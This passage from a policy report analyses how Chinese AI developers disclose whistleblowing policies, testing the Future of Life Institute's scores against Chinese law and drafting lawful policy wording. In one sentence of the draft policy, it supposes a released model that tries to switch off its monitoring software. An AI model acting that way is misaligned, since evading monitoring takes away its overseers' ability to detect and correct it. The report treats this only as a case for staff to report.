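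Z.ai deals with AI safety in a different part of the report. It lists "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security" among 22 topics that are material to the company, and it has an ethics committee that reviews models before their development can go ahead. The report describes no channel for staff to raise safety concerns with that committee. The ethics section mentions complaint and reporting channels for newly launched services, but these are probably the channels for the public that China's 2023 measures on generative AI require.

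Z.ai staff can also book a conversation with a "Chief Service Officer" or leave an anonymous note in suggestion boxes in the toilets on every floor. Z.ai presents both channels as part of its care for employees' well-being, and did not design them for safety warnings.

A company can complete the whole reporting template without saying how an employee should report a dangerous model. One item covers the share of a company's products recalled for safety and health reasons, and Z.ai answers that this is not relevant to its main business.

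#### What FLI missed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s entry for Z.ai reads "No public-facing whistleblower policy found". This is defensible if a policy means a complete document with procedures. But FLI also told Z.ai that the company had no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, and the ESG report describes both. Z.ai's board has nine members, three of them independent, and four committees. FLI may have meant that nobody outside the company can tell who has the power to stop a dangerous release, which would be a fairer criticism.

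Z.ai's ESG report should also move the company out of the lowest transparency tier under the standard that put Google and Meta in the middle tier in 2025.

Z.ai disclosed its reporting channel under the heading of anti-corruption in a report for investors, where it would have been easy to overlook. The company could have mentioned the channel in FLI's survey but skipped the whistleblowing section.

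Correcting the omission would barely change Z.ai's policy quality score. The report is most relevant to four of the 29 sub-indicators: anonymous reporting, the scope of reports, protection against retaliation and an impartial recipient. FLI gave either Alibaba or Mistral 2 out of 10 on each of these for similarly brief statements. If Z.ai received 2 points on all four, its total would rise from 0.0 to about 0.2. The omission has a larger effect on how people interpret the score, because they can easily take a zero to mean that Z.ai has no reporting system.

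### MiniMax's policy

MiniMax makes large language models, the Hailuo video generator and the chatbot app Talkie. Its shares began trading on 9 January 2026, the day after Z.ai's, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. It had to answer the same item of the ESG reporting code as Z.ai and gave a much fuller description.

According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), employees and outsiders can report under their own names or anonymously. They normally report to a supervisor or an internal control officer, but anyone whose report involves a conflict of interest can go directly to the chair of the audit committee. The internal control team sorts the reports, and the audit committee guides the investigation of serious matters. The company forbids retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion, harassment or discrimination, against people who report in good faith.

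In the most valuable term for AI staff, MiniMax recognises a right to report to regulatory and law enforcement agencies and states that confidentiality agreements do not restrict it. MiniMax might not receive full marks on FLI's sub-indicator for such exceptions, since its exception does not mention non-disparagement clauses or cover public disclosure. Still, FLI could not find a protection like MiniMax's at Meta or xAI.

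The exception could also help an engineer in a trade-secret dispute. If MiniMax sued her for giving test results to the Cyberspace Administration, she could reply that the company had told staff they were free to do so.

The right applies only to reports made "in accordance with applicable law", so it does not override secrecy law or the limits on sending records to foreign authorities. MiniMax does not explain this, and because it serves users outside China, its staff could reasonably wonder whether "regulatory agencies" includes foreign ones.

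#### Gaps in the description

MiniMax refers to hotlines, email and physical mailboxes, but the only contact detail it gives for reports is the postal address of its Shanghai office. Someone can send an anonymous letter, but investigators cannot write back with questions. MiniMax promises only its "best endeavours" to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, with exceptions for legal requirements and the needs of an investigation. It sets no deadlines for replying, offers no appeal and does not publish the number of reports it receives.

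Reporting to the audit committee chair could also create a legal problem that American companies don't have. Chinese law treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland for many purposes, and directors of companies listed there may live in the city or abroad. An engineer who sent such a director detailed results about biological weapons might be exporting important data. The company could avoid this by having staff on the mainland receive the evidence and arrange for the director to see it lawfully.

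It is unclear how far the policy covers AI safety. The annual report describes the whistleblowing mechanism in one place as support for the company's anti-bribery rules, and in another as open to reports on "financial, compliance, and other matters". An engineer who discovered a falsified safety test would have a good case for reporting it as either "illegal" or "fraudulent" conduct. If MiniMax knowingly released a dangerous model without breaking any rule, she would have to argue that the release was "improper". The company's list of 24 material issues does not include AI safety by name, although "product responsibility" comes close.

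FLI would probably put MiniMax in its middle transparency tier. The company refers readers to its website for its board diversity policy, but says it publicises its reporting channels through internal announcements. On policy quality, MiniMax's description of its whistleblowing policy touches on about a dozen of the 29 sub-indicators, including several on which Alibaba scored nothing, such as confidentiality and a separate channel for reports about executives. None of the dozen is specific to AI.

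These disclosures are also early. MiniMax and Z.ai both listed just after the 2025 financial year ended, so their first annual reports cover a year when they were still private. Their 2026 reports will be the first to cover nearly a full year as listed companies. Even then, the companies will be describing their own systems, and a good description does not show that employees trust a system or that managers follow it.

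### Alibaba's Code of Ethics

The Future of Life Institute's evidence on Alibaba's policy dates from 2014. Both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of its index link to a copy of the Code of Ethics that Alibaba filed with the US securities regulator that year, when its shares began trading in New York. The code has no provisions on AI safety, which is unsurprising because Alibaba didn't release its first Qwen model until 2023.

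The Code may not be Alibaba's main document on whistleblowing. According to FLI's summary, the Code refers to separate whistleblower rules and procedures that can change from time to time. Those rules probably cover details such as anonymous channels, deadlines and the independence of investigators, which account for many of the 29 sub-indicators. FLI scored only the Code, so Alibaba's score of 0.5 is weak evidence of what rules apply to Alibaba Cloud's engineers today.

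Alibaba's obligations have also grown since 2014. Its 2019 Hong Kong listing was secondary, which exempted it from the Corporate Governance Code. It converted to a primary listing in August 2024 and has since had to comply with D.2.6 or explain why not. Its recent annual and ESG reports are therefore the obvious places to look for a current description of its whistleblowing system, but FLI's entry on the policy cites neither. Newer evidence could raise Alibaba's policy score without improving its record on reporting culture, since the company's own code already forbade retaliation when it dismissed Zhou in 2021.

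Similar rules apply to other large Chinese AI developers that FLI does not grade, including Tencent, which is listed in Hong Kong, and Baidu, which is listed in New York. Tencent also publicises some of its internal investigations. In January 2023 it announced that it had dismissed more than 100 employees the previous year for misconduct such as bribery and embezzlement. A Chinese company can therefore publish something close to the outcome figures that FLI rewards, although a count of dismissals does not show how many cases began with an employee's report or what happened to the employees who made those reports.

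### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is privately held, so it does not have to set up a whistleblowing system for investors, describe one in an ESG report or explain why it has none. FLI's entry for DeepSeek is better supported than its entry for Z.ai, because DeepSeek has no listed-company annual report that the researchers could have overlooked. DeepSeek may still have unpublished internal rules.

Private ownership only partly explains why DeepSeek has not published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI and Anthropic were also private when they published theirs. If DeepSeek applied to list in Hong Kong, it would have to adopt a policy or explain why it had not.

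## Could a Chinese company score well

Chinese law causes serious difficulty for only four of the 29 sub-indicators. A Chinese company could score zero on all four and still beat every company in the index. Someone defending the Chinese companies could argue that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rewards companies for protecting disclosures that Chinese law forbids, that a Chinese company cannot lawfully promise that protection, and that its policy is therefore bound to score near zero. The first two claims are partly right, but the third is wrong because the company could still earn points on the other 25 sub-indicators without serious legal difficulty.

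### Which criteria the law affects

A Chinese company can choose to meet some sub-indicators, can meet others only within legal limits, and may be legally unable to meet one. FLI does not group its criteria this way, and lawyers could disagree about where individual sub-indicators belong.

| Dimension | Company can decide | Law sets limits | Law may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 7 | 1 | 0 |
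| Protections against retaliation | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Investigation | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| System governance | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **3** | **1** |

Most of the 25 criteria concern a company's internal practices. No Chinese law stops a company from acknowledging a report within seven days, hearing an appeal, training its managers or protecting staff who expose a falsified safety test.

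A few of the 25 criteria need adapting. An outside provider could not handle classified reports without clearance, and staff on the mainland might have to screen evidence before a director in Hong Kong sees it. Chinese officials could also demand the company's records, which limits any promise of confidentiality. But American courts can also order companies to hand over records, and FLI still gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 10 out of 10 for confidentiality.

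The other four are harder:

| Sub-indicator | Legal difficulty | Points at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Information about outside channels and the right to use them | Staff may report to Chinese authorities but need approval to send foreign authorities records stored in China | 0.25 |
| Exceptions to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | The company can give up its own claims but cannot release anyone from secrecy or data-security law | 0.29 |
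| Reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | Reports to Chinese regulators are generally lawful, but sending test results to a foreign body can be a crime | 0.50 |
| Responsible disclosure to the media | The company can promise not to retaliate, but police, prosecutors and individual executives can still act | 0.29 |

Disclosure to the media is the item the law may block, because a company's promise protects against only a small part of the risk an employee takes by going to the press.

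A Chinese company could score above zero on these items. OpenAI received 7 for its exceptions to confidentiality terms, even though it told FLI that the terms could still affect some public disclosures. It received 5 for protecting disclosures to the media, after explaining that its policy specifically protects reports to agencies that enforce the law. A Chinese company that protected reports to Chinese authorities in similar words could reasonably expect some credit.

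### Scores without the four items

Setting the four items to zero is a deliberately harsh test. The right-hand column below is this report's calculation, not FLI's, and applies the two-step average to the sub-scores FLI published in July 2026.

| Company | FLI's score | Score with the four items at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Google | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 4.5 |
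| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A company with full marks on the other 25 items | None | 8.7 |

A Chinese company could copy all of Anthropic's policy except the four difficult items and score 4.6, close to Meta's actual score and about ten times Alibaba's. Those four items are worth only 1.3 points in total, so they cannot explain the gap of more than five points between Anthropic and Alibaba.

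Chinese law leaves room for a score of up to 8.7, but no company is likely to reach that, since even the leaders score nothing on most of system governance. Even if the law also prevented companies from using an outside reporting provider, getting outside certification or earning any credit for confidentiality, the maximum would still be 7.7.

Some points would be easy to earn. A company would gain 1.5 points by protecting people who report broken safety commitments, deception about test results and poor risk management. Promising to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months would add 0.8. The five system governance items are worth another 2.0, but they take more work, such as training staff and paying for an audit. Together, these ten items would raise a company's score from zero to 4.3.

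### Mistral as a comparison

Mistral's score suggests that restrictive law is not the main cause of low scores. FLI gave the French developer 0.5, the same printed score as Alibaba, even though France has strong whistleblower protection. Mistral has to comply with both the EU's whistleblower Directive and the French law that implements it. French law also protects people who report a threat to the public interest, even if nobody has broken a rule.

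The Directive requires companies of Mistral's size to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. FLI has a sub-indicator for each deadline and gave Mistral zero on both. If Mistral obeys the law, it already does what both sub-indicators measure, but FLI could not tell because Mistral had not answered the survey and its public statement disclosed little more than a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel.

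French law does not require Mistral to be so brief. *A speak-up mindset*, published by the French industrial group Schneider Electric, refers readers to the company's whistleblowing policy and explains who receives a report and who can see it. Mistral also lets anyone download the code of conduct it expects suppliers to follow, according to its page *Do you have a Code of Conduct?*

The comparison with Mistral shows that a company can score near zero without any legal obstacle, but it does not establish why the three Chinese companies scored badly. Mistral may have kept quiet because it saw no benefit in publishing, while a Chinese company may have worried about how officials would react.

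It also shows that the score is a poor guide to an employee's safety. An engineer dismissed by Mistral for reporting a danger could rely on a law written for whistleblowers, while one dismissed by Alibaba would probably have to rely on ordinary dismissal law. The Mistral engineer's protection had a gap when FLI collected its evidence, because the Directive did not yet cover reports of AI Act breaches, although AIWI notes that insiders might already have been protected if another EU law covered the same problem.

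### From a policy score to a governance grade

A good policy would not guarantee a good grade for governance and accountability, because reviewers also consider company structure and past conduct. Anthropic and Google scored only 0.1 apart on policy quality, but Anthropic received a B for governance and Google DeepMind a C-. FLI describes Google DeepMind only as part of a for-profit company. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a growing share of the board. Reviewers also marked Google DeepMind down for complaints of retaliation.

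A thorough policy would still make an F hard to justify, because an F on FLI's grading scale means a company has "no credible accountability framework". A D means weak governance with limited reporting channels, and a C requires basic accountability mechanisms.

If Z.ai's governance grade rose from an F to a C-, its overall score would increase by 0.17 to 0.33 points, enough to move it from a D- to a D. The same improvement would raise DeepSeek's overall score from 0.47 to between 0.64 and 0.80, so its overall grade might still be an F.

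A new policy would not erase Alibaba's dismissal of Zhou, but the company could give reviewers newer evidence. For example, it could lawfully run an anonymous survey in China on whether staff feel safe raising concerns. A Chinese company could also improve its structure by giving independent directors the power to stop a dangerous release.

### High scores without protection

Conversely, a Chinese company could publish an excellent policy, score well on it and keep punishing people who speak up. The policy score cannot rule this out, since FLI bases it on documents and survey answers.

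Meta scored 10 each for listing forbidden forms of retaliation, for confidentiality and for protecting honest mistakes, while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores "reasonable" but found that this enforcement undermined them.

The 29 sub-indicators covered part of the problem. Meta scored zero for exceptions to non-disparagement agreements and zero for protecting disclosures to the media, but together those zeros lowered its score by less than 0.6 points. Reviewers had to use Meta's track record to account for the rest, and they gave the company a D+. The dispute was over a memoir, so it is only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat a safety engineer.

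Staff may also distrust a policy that looks good to outsiders. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a public appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many insiders the group interviewed did not know or understand their company's system. Some suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing or would be used against them. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the company's whistleblowing training. A company could earn full marks for such training while discouraging staff from attending it. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, so its findings do not show how common these fears are.

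Google's results are another reason for caution. The company came second on policy quality in FLI's index, but AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed it among the bottom three. The two compared different sets of companies, and a policy that ranks well among AI developers may rank poorly against those of banks and manufacturers.

Publication is useful despite these problems because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it later does. AIWI therefore treats publication as necessary but insufficient. It also looks for a statement that the policy gives employees enforceable rights, which none of FLI's sub-indicators requires. This matters in China, where a company could publish an English policy for investors without adding it to the rules an arbitrator would apply to its staff.

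### One standard or several

FLI uses absolute standards so that expectations are the same "regardless of company size or geography". It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, but this does not lower the standard for any grade.

An index could reasonably adjust its criteria by country. If a company earns points for promising to protect disclosures that the law forbids, it has an incentive to make promises it cannot keep. An engineer in Hangzhou who trusted such a promise and sent test results abroad could go to prison.

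Specialists already adjust some of their advice to local law. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or nobody has dealt with persistent wrongdoing, but they do not recommend such protection for the United States, because it is "unprecedented" there. This is only a partial precedent for FLI, since Ganz and Koch were advising lawmakers, who have to pass a bill, whereas an index can give credit for protections that no legislature would adopt.

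The argument for a single standard is that if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, people elsewhere face the same risk whether its developer is in Hangzhou or San Francisco. They need to know whether the developer's staff can warn them. A lower standard for Chinese companies would hide that their staff have fewer ways to give such a warning.

Adjustments would also be hard to limit. American companies could ask FLI to drop the item on media disclosures for them, since the Senate bill that Bullock and Arnold analysed does not protect such disclosures, but their case would be weak because a company may promise more protection than the law requires. Google scored 10 on the item. A Chinese company can also go beyond its legal duties, except where the law forbids the disclosure itself.

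Adjusting for legal restrictions would barely change the scores. If FLI removed the four difficult items for every company, Alibaba would rise from 0.46 to 0.53, both of which round to 0.5. DeepSeek and Z.ai would stay at zero, and Anthropic would rise slightly to 5.8. A single standard is therefore the better choice for scoring policy quality, as long as FLI tells readers which promises the law restricts.

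Differences between countries matter more when reviewers interpret a company's record. Chinese journalists have less freedom to report on retaliation, so a lack of press reports of retaliation at DeepSeek is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for an American company. Reviewers could allow for this without lowering any standard, especially if FLI expanded its one-sentence summary of Chinese whistleblower protection.

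### What a lawful policy could say

A Chinese company could address all 29 sub-indicators without telling anyone to break the law. The wording below is a sketch that a Chinese lawyer would need to check.

1. *We adopted this policy after consulting our staff, and we publish it in Chinese and English. It is part of every employment contract and overrides any company rule that conflicts with it.* The second sentence would stop the company from dismissing a whistleblower under a different rule, as Alibaba did with Zhou.

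2. *This policy protects current and former employees, applicants, contractors, shareholders and suppliers. It also protects anyone who helps them report and anyone who investigates a report.*

3. *You may report a breach of the law, our code of conduct or our safety commitments. You may also report false or suppressed test results, misleading statements to regulators, poor security, and any serious danger from our models, even if nobody has broken a rule. You need reasonable grounds but not proof.* This would cover the engineer whose company knowingly releases a model that tries to switch off its monitoring software.

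4. *You can report in person, by phone or through an anonymous inbox that lets investigators reply to you. An outside provider in China runs the inbox. Reports about executives go directly to the independent directors. Report classified matters only through our cleared channel.*

5. *We will acknowledge your report within seven days and give you feedback within three months. The investigators will come from outside the department concerned and will have the technical knowledge to judge your report. You may appeal to the audit committee.*

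6. *You may report to a competent Chinese authority at any time without telling us first. No confidentiality agreement or non-disparagement clause restricts such a report, and you may include our trade secrets if they are relevant.* The company should list the authorities' contact details and explain which subjects each one covers. It should also say that a classified matter may go only to an authority cleared to receive it.

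7. *We will not punish you for a lawful report to a foreign regulator or AI safety body. Chinese law restricts what you may send abroad, even if it is not a state secret. We will pay for independent legal advice, and we will apply for official approval if you ask us to.* The warning could keep an employee from committing a crime by accident.

8. *If we and the authorities have failed to act, or the public faces imminent danger, we will not dismiss or sue you for an honest public warning. The warning must not reveal state secrets, important data or personal information. We cannot protect you from prosecution. If one of our executives sues you, we will pay for your defence.* Without the sentence on prosecution, an employee could mistake the company's promise for legal immunity.

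9. *Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, harassment, legal action, withholding equity and refusing to renew a contract. If we take any such step within 90 days of your report, we must prove to the independent directors that the report was not the reason. We will check for retaliation for a year after the investigation ends.* Ganz and Koch recommend a similar 90-day presumption for legislation, based on a Californian law. The reference to renewal protects staff on fixed-term contracts.

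10. *This policy does not permit anyone to disclose a state secret. Only an authorised body can classify information, and we will not mark ordinary test results as secret.*

11. *We will keep your identity confidential unless the law requires us to reveal it, and we will tell you first if we are allowed to. We store reports securely in China and delete them after seven years unless the law requires us to keep them longer. We train all staff to use this policy and do not tell managers who asked about it.*

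12. *Every year we will publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the outcomes and the number of retaliation complaints. We will also publish the results of an outside audit and an anonymous staff survey.* A low number of reports would not necessarily be good news, as AIWI points out. If the survey showed that staff were afraid to use the system, outsiders would know how to read the number.
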